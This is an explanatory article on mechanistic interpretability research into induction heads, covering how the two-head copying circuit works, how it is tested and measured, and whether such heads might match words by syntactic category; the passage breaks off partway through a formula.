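# Induction heads and in-context learning: from copying exact tokens to matching syntactic categories

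## What induction heads, in-context learning and syntactic categories are

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. When the model has just read a word that also appeared earlier in the text, the head finds what followed it earlier and makes the model more likely to predict that again. Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer toy models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads, or looser versions of them, might be responsible for most of a large model's in-context learning, which is its ability to pick things up from its prompt. A further idea is that some of the looser versions may match words by grammatical type, so that any determiner ("the", "my", "every") counts as a repeat of any other determiner,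 and any noun as a repeat of any other noun.

Judging these ideas takes some vocabulary, and the literature uses parts of it in more than one sense.

### From tokens to attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training uses a large amount of text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The usual score is the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

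Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a series of additions, in which a component reads the vector at a position, computes an update and adds it back. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is built by addition, a researcher can ask how much a single component directly raised or lowered a token's logit.

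Two sorts of component write to the stream. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and they are the only components that do. A head in effect makes a choice of where to look and a choice of what to carry over. Its output at position *i* is

output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*,  summed over all positions *j* up to and including *i*

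where *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j* and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight, the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*. The weights add up to one. One pair of learned matrices, the query-key circuit, sets them by comparing the vector at *i* with the vector at each *j*. Another pair, the output-value circuit (here *W*), determines what the head takes from the positions it attends to. Because the two circuits are separate, a head can select a position for one reason and carry away something quite different from it. Induction depends on exactly that.

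### The induction rule and the test for it

Write [A] and [B] for any two tokens. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the induction rule is to predict [B]:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Olsson and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The current token is "cat", and the earlier "cat" was followed by "sat", so an induction head attends to "sat" and raises its logit. Once the model has written "sat", the head raises the logit of "on" in the same way, and this continues to the end of the sentence. This is why induction heads are good at repeating whole passages.

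The rule applies whatever A and B are. A memorised statistic works differently: a model can learn during training that "York" often follows "New", but this is no help with two tokens that never stood together in the training text. An induction head needs only one earlier occurrence, in the text at hand. (It also needs a partner, a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the one before it.)

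In 2021 the name covered a loose cluster of behaviours and mechanisms. That was workable for two-layer models, whose weights researchers could analyse directly. In larger models the mechanism becomes more complex, even if the principle stays the same, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note in their survey of the field. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined the heads by behaviour. Take a sequence of completely random tokens, repeat it, and run the model over the result. An induction head is one that shows two properties:

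- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the current token, or the last few tokens, the first time round.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The random tokens rule out heads that only look like induction heads. In an ordinary sentence, a head might attend to an earlier word because that word would fit well a little later, without matching anything. In random text, no token fits better than any other, so only the repetition can guide the head.

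To compute the standard score for prefix matching, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use fifty random tokens followed by the same fifty, and average the attention that each token in the second half pays to the token after its own first occurrence. For instance, token 63 is a copy of token 13, so the score uses its attention to token 14. A perfect head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.014. Copying is measured separately, by the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, but the two measures were closely correlated in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, and they mostly report the attention score.

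Heads vary continuously in how strongly they behave like induction heads, although Olsson and colleagues found a clear group far above chance. Any count of induction heads therefore depends on a cutoff. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the top 2 per cent in each model, which is about three of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 and about twenty of the 1,024 in a model with seven billion parameters. This rule is practical, but it would classify some heads as induction heads in any model, even one that had none.

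The test involves only exact matching. Passing it shows that a head can match a token to an identical earlier token, but not whether the head does anything more flexible on ordinary prose. Olsson and colleagues deliberately kept the definition narrow so that they could investigate that question.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The term applies whether the model acquires a new ability or only finds one it already had, a question Olsson and colleagues describe as controversial. The term is also ambiguous in practice, because researchers measure in-context learning in two quite different ways.

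Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples. This sense of in-context learning became famous with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Yin and Steinhardt measure it on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contains ten input-output pairs and an eleventh input, for which the model must produce the output.

The token-loss difference measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, averaged over many ordinary texts. If the average loss were 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the difference would be 0.4, and the model would typically give the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Olsson and colleagues introduced the measure as the "in-context learning score" and subtracted the other way round, so a more negative number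 meant more learning. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and reported that other choices led to the same conclusions. They liked that the measure is general, since nobody has to pick a set of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and renamed it the token-loss difference so that people wouldn't confuse it with few-shot accuracy.

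The confusion matters because a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model whose only in-context skill is exact copying would have a good token-loss difference on long news articles, because by the 500th token the names of the people and places have come up several times and each repeat is easy to predict. But it would fail on a few-shot prompt of opposites such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", where the answer, "late", appears nowhere in the prompt. The current token is a colon, so the induction rule promotes the tokens that followed the earlier colons, "cold" and "short", which are both wrong.

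The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Another model might infer the task from ten pairs of opposites and answer correctly every time, yet gain nothing from repeated names in a long article. Ten pairs take up roughly forty tokens, so the model could finish learning before the 50th token, where the token-loss difference starts measuring improvement.

Giving opposites is an abstractive task, meaning the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. In an extractive task, such as picking the one animal out of a list of words, the answer is in the prompt, so copying helps more. Few-shot accuracy can therefore depend on the mix of tasks tested.

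Olsson and colleagues expected the general measure to track, on average, performance on specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt removed different groups of heads from trained models, found that the two measures responded differently, and concluded that they capture "two very different things". A claim that induction heads explain in-context learning is hard to assess without knowing which measure the researchers used.

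### What a syntactic category is, and what resembles one

A syntactic category is a class of words that can fill the same positions in sentences. Linguists test for this by substituting one word for another. "Train", "surgeon" and "idea" all fit in "The ___ was late", but "arrived" and "of" do not. The words that fit are nouns. Similarly, "my", "every" and "that" can replace "the", and all four are determiners. Linguists also consider word endings, such as the plural *-s*, and the kind of meaning a word expresses, but position is the criterion that matters here.

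Syntactic categories can be coarse or fine. "Train" and "furniture" are both nouns that fit after "the", but only "train" fits after "a", so a finer scheme could put them in different categories. Many words also belong to more than one category. "Permit" is a noun in "she has a permit" and a verb in "they permit it", so a model has to infer its category from context.

A head that matched by category would treat "every" as a repeat of "the". If "the surgeon" had appeared earlier in the text, the head would respond to "every" by raising the probability of nouns in general, including "train" and "idea" as well as "surgeon". Several other relations between words are easy to confuse with belonging to the same category. The table shows what would count as an earlier match for the word "doctor" under each.

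| What the two items share | An earlier match for "doctor" |
|---|---|
| Token | "doctor" |
| Meaning | "physician" |
| Semantic class (occupations) | "plumber" |
| Role in a pattern (the repeated item) | "seven" in "seven of seven", if the text now runs "doctor blue doctor" |
| Syntactic category (singular noun) | "puddle" |

Words can have nearly the same meaning but belong to different syntactic categories, like "arrive" and "arrival", which cannot replace each other in a sentence. Words in the same category can also differ widely in meaning, as "doctor" and "puddle" do. Semantic classes such as colours or months are harder to separate from syntactic categories, because their members usually share a category too. If a head attends from "April" to an earlier "October", it could be responding to the match between two months or between two nouns. To find out which, researchers have to test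 it on a noun that is not a month, such as "puddle".

Careful work can shift between semantic and syntactic categories. Aoyama and colleagues asked whether categories in training text help induction heads form. They said they suspected this because induction heads copy abstract patterns such as "semantic categories", for example a colour followed by an object. They then built artificial languages with 10,000 meaningless tokens, in which tokens in the same category had similar next-token distributions. The average cosine similarity was 0.4 within a category and 0.1 between categories. Because the tokens have no meanings, these categories cannot be semantic. They are much closer to syntactic categories, but they are defined only by what comes after a word, while the usual definition also covers what comes before.

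A token's role in a pattern is different from both its meaning and its syntactic category. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, two short sequences that followed either the rule ABA or the rule ABB, and then a third sequence to complete. The tokens were random and the sequences had none in common. The model was right 95 per cent of the time, which neither meaning nor grammar can account for. A token also has its role only within one pattern. Yang and colleagues built their main test on pairs of prompts in which the same token was A in one and B in the other, whereas a word like "doctor" would be a noun in both.

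Noun-verb-noun differs from ABA in what a model needs to recognize the pattern. In ABA, the first and last items are the same token, and that repetition is enough to identify their role. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads that use this repetition by attending from the third token of each example back to whichever earlier token was identical to it. "Doctors avoid puddles" contains no repeated token, so a model can learn that its first and last words are of the same kind only from how those words, or words like them, are used elsewhere. Heads that track roles are therefore good evidence that matching can go beyond the identity of the current token, but weak evidence that it follows syntactic categories.

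### The chain of claims

The case for category matching rests on five claims. Each could turn out false even if all those before it were true.

1. Induction heads exist in trained language models, and they copy. The test on repeated random tokens addresses this directly.

2. Induction heads underlie in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggested that they account for the majority of it in large models, on evidence they called "preliminary and indirect" and rated as weaker for large models than for small ones. "Underlie" can mean that the heads do the work in the finished model, or only that the model needed them at some point in training. The answer may also differ between few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference.

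3. A more abstract version of induction exists. In fuzzy matching, the model completes [A\*][B\*] … [A] with [B], where A\* and B\* are merely similar to A and B in its internal representation. Olsson and colleagues offer translation as an example: the head finds the foreign counterpart of the current word, looks at what followed it, and promotes the counterpart of that.

4. The abstract version matches syntactic categories. The 2022 proposal required similarity "in some space" and left open what kind. Translation pairs, for one, share a meaning and usually a category as well, so they cannot decide the matter.

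5. Category matching makes a difference to what models can do. A head might match determiners to determiners and add very little, because a model trained on English already has every reason to expect a noun, or an adjective and then a noun, after "the". The behaviour would be most useful where training gives no such guidance, as with an invented word or an unfamiliar language whose categories the model can learn only from the prompt.

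## How the circuit finds and copies a token

The first of the five claims is the easiest to check directly, because researchers can trace the copying through the weights of very small transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does this for models with at most two layers and no MLPs, typically with twelve attention heads per layer. MLPs are a large part of a normal transformer. Without them, the model is almost entirely linear once the attention weights are fixed, so a head's effect on a prediction reduces to a product of matrices.

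### The difficulty for a single head

An induction head has to attend to a token because of what came before that token. In the text "this dog ran that cat slept this", the final "this" should lead the head to attend to "dog" solely because "dog" follows an earlier "this".

A head sets its attention by giving every pair of positions a score:

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *x*(*i*) · *Q* · *x*(*j*)ᵀ

Here *Q* is the query-key matrix, and the ᵀ turns a row of numbers into a column so that the product is a single number. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

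*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)),  summed over all positions *k* up to and including *i*

In the first layer, *x*(*j*) is just the embedding of the token at position *j*, the vector the model has learned for that token. The score can therefore depend on "this", on "dog" and on the distance between them, but not on the word before "dog", because no component has yet moved that information to the position of "dog".

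One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues judged that ten of the twelve heads in one such model mainly copied tokens. These heads raise the probability of a token from earlier in the text wherever the training statistics make it a plausible next word. The resulting patterns involve an earlier token, the current token and a prediction, as in "keep … in mind". A head stores them as two tables, one linking the earlier token to the current one and the other linking the earlier token to the prediction. A head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also support the erroneous "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

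### Two heads in sequence

With a second layer, one head can prepare information for another. The first head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. After the first layer, the vector at "dog" therefore contains both the embedding of "dog" and a record that the previous token was "this".

Finding the previous position requires only positional information. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied encode positions as sine waves, so moving one step back amounts to a rotation, which a query-key matrix can apply. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, includes a version that is easier to check. From position *i*, it gives position *j* the score 2(*i* − 1)*j* − *j*², which is highest at *j* = *i* − 1. From position 7, positions 5, 6 and 7 score 35,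 36 and 35.

The second head of the pair is the induction head itself. Write *e* for a token's embedding and *P* for the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head's score for position *j* then includes the term

*e*(current token) · *Q* · *P*ᵀ · *e*(token before *j*)ᵀ

This term compares the current token with the token before *j*. If the combined matrix *Q* · *P*ᵀ gives a high value for identical tokens and a low one otherwise, the head will attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the keys, the vectors that represent the positions a head might attend to. In Q-composition, the output enters the query, which represents the position doing the attending, and in V-composition it enters the values, the content the head copies.

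The record of the previous token has to stay separate from the token's own embedding, or the head would confuse a "dog" that follows "this" with "this" itself. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how trained models keep the two separate in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. He found that the previous-token head writes its copy into a different part of the vector, and that the induction head's query-key matrix translates the copy back into the usual form for the comparison.

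Once the head has found "dog", its output-value matrix raises the logit of "dog". The head needs the record of "this" only to find "dog". If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and copy almost nothing from it.

### A worked example

Suppose an idealised induction head gives a position a score of 4 if the token before it equals the current token, and 0 otherwise. The current token is the "this" at position 7.

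| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | exp(score) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | this | none | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 2 | dog | this | 4 | 54.6 | 0.901 |
| 3 | ran | dog | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 4 | that | ran | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 5 | cat | that | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 6 | slept | cat | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 7 | this | slept | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |

The exponentials add up to 60.6, so "dog" receives 54.6/60.6, or about 0.90, of the attention. "Cat" follows "that", which is a determiner like "this", but under exact matching the shared category doesn't raise the score of "cat".

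Suppose that the output-value matrix raises each token's own logit by 5 times the attention it receives. The logit of "dog" rises by about 4.5 and that of "cat" by about 0.08. This multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by about 83, before counting the effects of other parts of the model.

If the text were "this dog ran this cat slept this", "dog" and "cat" would each score 4 and get about 0.48 of the attention. For the head to favor the more recent match, its score needs a small extra term that grows with position.

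A score of 4 is enough for seven tokens but not for a long text. With 1,000 positions and one match, the matching position would get only about 5 per cent of the attention, because the 999 others would each add 1 to the total. Getting back to 90 per cent would take a score of about 9.1. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, if the best position leads all others by γ, the attention weights differ from a perfect all-or-nothing choice by at most 2*n*·exp(−γ) in total, where *n* is the number of positions. The lead therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

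The zeros in the table are also an idealisation. The heads in these models compare tokens through vectors of 64 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Vectors this short cannot produce one fixed score for every identical pair and exactly zero for every other pair. They can come close, because a space of many dimensions has room for a very large number of vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. Some pairs of different tokens will still score above zero, which could allow matching by similarity.

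### Checking the weights

To confirm that a trained head works this way, researchers need to show that the matrix comparing tokens favours identical pairs and that the matrix producing the output promotes the token the head reads. Each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries when expanded over the whole vocabulary, so Elhage and colleagues used a summary based on eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an output-value matrix, a positive eigenvalue means some weighted group of tokens raises the logits of that same group. Perfect copying, in which every token raises its own logit and no other, would make all the eigenvalues positive. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

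An output-value matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even if some tokens don't raise their own logits. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which record each token's effect on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and noted that other summaries and their own inspection of the matrices were consistent with the eigenvalue results.

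In the two-layer model, every induction head scored close to the maximum on both matrices. The heads had been picked out partly for strong K-composition, but this did not guarantee the high scores, so the result is not circular. Strength measures only the size of a matrix, and a large matrix could have had negative eigenvalues, which would have made the head avoid matches. The selection also did nothing to ensure that the output-value matrices copied.

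More recent work suggests that transformers readily learn this pair of heads when a task calls for it. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, replaced words with random vectors, so there was no fixed association to memorise. The last vector was correlated with one hidden earlier vector, and the model had to output a version of the vector that followed the hidden one. Across two architectures and depths of 2 to 32 layers, the models that solved the task used strong previous-token and induction heads, and the previous-token heads always came in an earlier layer. Gonon and colleagues designed the task to make this circuit the natural solution, so the result shows that transformers learn it reliably but does not show how much they rely on it for ordinary text.

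### A second route in GPT-2

A different circuit, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, can produce the same behaviour. They reported evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds information about position directly to the residual stream.

In the example, an earlier head at position 7 would attend to the previous "this" at position 1 and copy its position rather than the word. The induction head would then add one to that position and attend to position 2, where "dog" is. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head changes the induction head's query. The keys need no record of the previous token.

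The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed could not use pointer arithmetic, because they supply position only when computing attention scores and never store it in the residual stream. The same is true of models with rotary encoding, a popular method of representing position. In K-composition the induction head compares the tokens, whereas in pointer arithmetic the earlier head compares them and the induction head only uses the resulting position to decide where to attend. To find out what counts as a match in pointer arithmetic, a researcher would therefore have to examine the earlier head.

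### Why one layer is not enough

A single first-layer head cannot perform induction for the reason already given: its score for a position cannot depend on the token before that position. But a layer has many heads, and they might manage together what none could do alone. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this requires a very large layer. In their version of the task, the model must output, for each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer that does this for texts of *n* tokens must satisfy

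*h* · *m* · *p* ≥ *c* · *n*

where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the length of the vectors, *p* the number of bits of precision and *c* a constant.

The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob has a number that tells him which bit he needs. Alice doesn't know the number and Bob can't tell her, so she must send at least *k* bits to be sure he gets the right one. The proof arranges Alice's bits in a sequence with a marker before each. Bob sets the marker before the bit he needs to "?" and all the others to 0, and the sequence ends with another "?". The correct induction output at the end is the bit Bob needs.

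In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final position is a ratio of two sums over the sequence. Each token's contribution to these sums depends only on that token and its position, so Alice can add up the contributions of her own bits and send Bob the totals, which take roughly *h* · *m* · *p* bits for all the heads. Bob then adds the contributions of his markers and computes the answer. Since Alice must send at least *k* bits for Bob to do this, *h* · *m* · *p* cannot be much smaller than *k*.

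This argument doesn't apply to a model with two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's bits can contain a copy of the marker before it, which belongs to Bob, so Alice can no longer compute her totals alone. Two layers are also sufficient. Sanford and colleagues cite a construction that Bietti and colleagues published in 2023, which uses one head in each layer. If the vocabulary is no larger than the length of the text, the number of heads and the length of the vectors stay fixed as the text grows, and the precision grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Doubling the length of the text doubles the minimum size of a one-layer model, while a two-layer model needs only a fixed number of extra bits.

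The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with the length of the text, and it doesn't by itself explain the results from Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models. For a layer with 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 147,000, while their texts were at most 2,048 tokens long. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that size. A better explanation is that such a solution would have to combine many heads in an elaborate way that training is unlikely to find. Bietti and colleagues found one-layer models difficult to train on a version of the task, while two-layer models learned it.

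*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that, under a technical assumption, a two-layer model with only one attention head per layer and no MLPs cannot match on the last four or more tokens.

### How much the circuit explains

The circuit is the simplest one that could produce induction, but it may not fully explain how a real induction head works. Redwood Research has tested the explanation in several ways on two-layer models without MLPs.

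In the replication, Scherlis replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution remained, defining that contribution as the rise in loss when the head is removed. For the previous-token head, always attending to the token just before recovered 99 per cent of the contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65 per cent. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], added another 10 per cent, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

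This test concerns only where the heads attend. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), also at Redwood, tested whether information inside the model travels by the routes that the minimal circuit describes. They kept the real text on the paths that the circuit needs and fed a different, randomly chosen text into all the other paths through the induction heads. If the account were complete, the loss on every token would stay the same, which they score as 100 per cent. A score of 0 per cent means that the account does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant.

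| Part of the induction head | Minimal circuit | With first-layer relays added |
|---|---|---|
| Values (what it copies) | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query (the current token) | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys (the token before each position) | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The right-hand column includes the transformed copies of each token that several first-layer heads add to the stream because they attend largely to their own position. The induction heads have learned to use these copies as well as the original embeddings, and including them raised the total from 28.2 to 48.6 per cent. The keys barely improved, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took as a sign that tokens further back than the immediately preceding one also mattered.

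An earlier Redwood study had used a related method, causal scrubbing, on the same kind of model. The researchers considered only tokens after which induction was likely to help. They also compared average losses rather than losses on each token, which is more lenient because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The minimal circuit recovered 35 per cent of the induction heads' contribution. Adding the first-layer relays raised this to 62 per cent, and letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76 per cent. The researchers reached 89 per cent by also allowing for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the same token, and for the previous-token head's odd behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words.

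The relays give the current token's identity more than one path to the head, but the head still matches on that token. Much of the gap between 35 and 89 per cent comes from these extra paths, and it gives little reason to doubt that the heads perform induction. The use of earlier tokens does change the matching rule, since the head then attends more to places where more of the context agrees.

Two other findings support that second correction. Elhage and colleagues found a software error in one of their original diagrams, and the corrected version shows that two of their induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found heads that use the tokens before an earlier occurrence to select the successors that are predictive. Even in tiny models, then, "find the same token and copy the next one" is only a good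 first approximation of what an induction head does.

### One name for two things

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads largely by their mechanism, while Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour. Some interpretability researchers have objected that these are different concepts with the same name, and that people switch between them. A writer may, for example, introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit, then cite evidence about large-model heads that have only passed the behavioural test.

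Passing the copying test on random text does not show which mechanism a head uses or what else it does. A head can pass without the K-composition circuit by using pointer arithmetic, and could also pass by relying on a more elaborate combination of earlier layers. A head might also do something much more complicated on ordinary prose and fall back on copying when the text is random. For example, the translation head that Olsson and colleagues describe passes the test, but its score does not show that it also helps with translation.

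In the small models without MLPs, every induction head that Olsson and colleagues had examined had both the behaviour and the mechanism, but they acknowledged that they could not reverse-engineer the heads in models with MLPs. There is some reason to expect the mechanism to carry over, since Elhage and colleagues reported that large models contain many induction heads and that K-composition with a previous-token head is their basic building block. However, this composition may be only a small part of how those heads work, and even in the two-layer models the minimal circuit left out a good deal.

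In large models, a high prefix-matching score does not show how a head works, so researchers have to trace the head's inputs to find out. Removing high-scoring heads removes everything those heads do, so a resulting drop in performance does not show that exact matching was responsible.

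## Why the same circuit could match categories, and why that might matter

The design of the induction circuit allows it to match different tokens, because the induction head compares vectors, and the vectors of different tokens can share components. If "this" and "every" share a component that marks them as determiners, a query-key matrix that picks out that component will give the pair a high score. The head would then attend from "every" to the word that followed "this", and the rest of the circuit would work as it does for identical tokens.

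### From similar tokens to shared categories

Olsson and colleagues made a general version of this argument. They noted that an induction head resembles a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which finds the earlier case most similar to a new one and predicts the same outcome. Exact matching counts only identical tokens as neighbours, while fuzzy matching, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], also counts similar ones. They suggested that the more complex heads in large models differ from the simple ones by comparing more than one preceding token and by matching and copying "more abstract and sophisticated linguistic features". They did not name syntactic category among these features.

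They also considered two explanations for how a single head could both repeat random tokens and do something more abstract. The head may always match by similarity, with literal copying as a special case, because the token most similar to "this" is another "this". Or it may draw on two kinds of information. Raw embeddings would support literal copying, while the output of earlier layers, which might represent an English word and its French translation in nearly the same way, would support the abstract behaviour. Either explanation could also account for a head that matches syntactic categories.

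For the circuit to match categories, the current token's vector must contain its category, the previous-token head must copy each token's category to the next position, and the induction head must compare the current token's category with the copied ones. "Every" is always a determiner, so its embedding can contain its category and two layers are enough. "Permit" can be a noun or a verb, so an earlier layer must first determine which from the preceding words, and the circuit then needs at least three layers. Some words stay ambiguous even with the extra layer. "That" is a determiner in "that cat slept" but not in "he said that cats sleep", and since attention heads only carry information forwards, the vector at "that" can never reflect the word after it.

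Researchers look for this kind of information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but Millière and Buckner (2024) emphasise in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that this does not show that any attention head uses it.

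Comparing categories takes fewer dimensions than comparing tokens. A matrix with a 1 for every pair of tokens in the same category and a 0 for every other pair needs only one dimension per category. The heads in the two-layer models use 64 numbers for comparison, which is enough for twenty categories but can represent 50,000 distinct tokens only approximately. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to prevent a head from matching categories.

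No published work seems to make the whole argument for syntactic categories. The philosophers Millière and Buckner come fairly close. They describe an induction head as attending to "whichever prior token is most similar to the current one", with similarity depending on what the model has learned. In their example, a text begins "the cat sat on the mat. The dog", and the head could treat "dog" as a repeat of "cat" and promote "sat". "Cat" and "dog" are both singular nouns, but they also both name animals, so the example fits matching by meaning equally well.

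Millière and Buckner also compare the part of the vector that stores the previous token to a variable in a computer program, because the circuit handles the contents the same way whatever they are. If that is right, this part of the vector could store a category as easily as a token.

The most explicit version comes from *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which describes a transformer with hand-designed weights. The transformer's attention matches abstract labels as well as particular symbols. The labels stand for slots in a template, such as "first slot" and "second slot", and the network assigns them largely by finding which strings recur in the prompt. They are therefore closer to the roles in an ABA pattern than to syntactic categories such as noun and determiner. Smolensky and colleagues state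 that they studied what a transformer can compute, not what training would lead it to learn.

### A worked example with categories

The idealised head from the previous section scored a position 4 if the token before it was identical to the current token. Suppose it now adds 2 if the two tokens share a category. The text is "this dog ran that cat slept", followed by either "every", which has not appeared before, or "this", which has.

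| Position | Token | Token before it | Score for "every" | Attention | Score for "this" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | this | none | 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | dog | this | 2 | 0.374 | 6 | 0.970 |
| 3 | ran | dog | 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | that | ran | 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | cat | that | 2 | 0.374 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 6 | slept | cat | 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 7 | every / this | slept | 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.002 |

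Under exact matching, "every" would have matched nothing, so each of the seven positions would have received a seventh of the attention. With the category bonus, "dog" and "cat" get about 0.37 each. When the last word is "this", "dog" gets 0.97, slightly more than the 0.90 it got under exact matching, because an identical token also shares the category. The same head therefore does both kinds of matching without any switch between them, attending mostly to the word after an exact match if there is one and to the words after category matches otherwise.

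The standard test for induction heads would not reveal the category bonus. Suppose two fifths of the fifty repeated tokens are nouns, including token 63. At that token, this mixed head would put about 0.65 of its attention on the correct position, easily enough to count as an ordinary induction head. A head with only the category bonus would treat all the nouns alike and put about 0.03 on the correct position, which is not far above chance, so it would probably fail the test and go unnoticed.

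Another difficulty arises in longer texts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many different words can follow "the" or "a" within a single text, which makes even exact matching difficult. Matching by category makes this much worse. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a hundred of them determiners, a head that reached "every" would give the words after those determiners about 45 per cent of its attention in total but less than half a per cent each, so it would retrieve an average of all hundred words rather than a single one.

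### Partial matches and how to weigh them

An average can itself be useful. If "dog" followed "this" three times in a text and "cat" followed it once, a head that attends equally to all four places retrieves a mixture of three parts "dog" to one part "cat". These proportions match how often each word followed "this", so they are a reasonable estimate of what will follow it next. Researchers call this kind of head a statistical induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced one in small transformers trained on sequences of ten symbols, where the next symbol depended only on the current one, and found that the circuit had the same two steps as the one for text.

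A head can also require a longer match. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages and examined one with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they could supply the identities of the last two tokens. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. Akyürek and colleagues call this an *n*-gram head, where an *n*-gram is a run of *n* tokens. Such heads also help with real text. When the researchers replaced two layers of a 340-million-parameter language model with layers built around fixed heads that match one, two and three tokens, its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 16.96 to 15.82.

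*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that models trained on sequences where each symbol depended on the previous two eventually reached the best possible predictions. But on real text, a longer match is more informative and also much rarer. "Dog" may have appeared twenty times and "the old dog" only once or never. Older statistical language models dealt with this by blending the estimates from long and short contexts, and D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do something similar. The circuit compares the last *k* tokens of the text with the *k* tokens before each earlier position, and notes where they agree. Write *M* for the set of places that agree. The probability it gives to token *m* is

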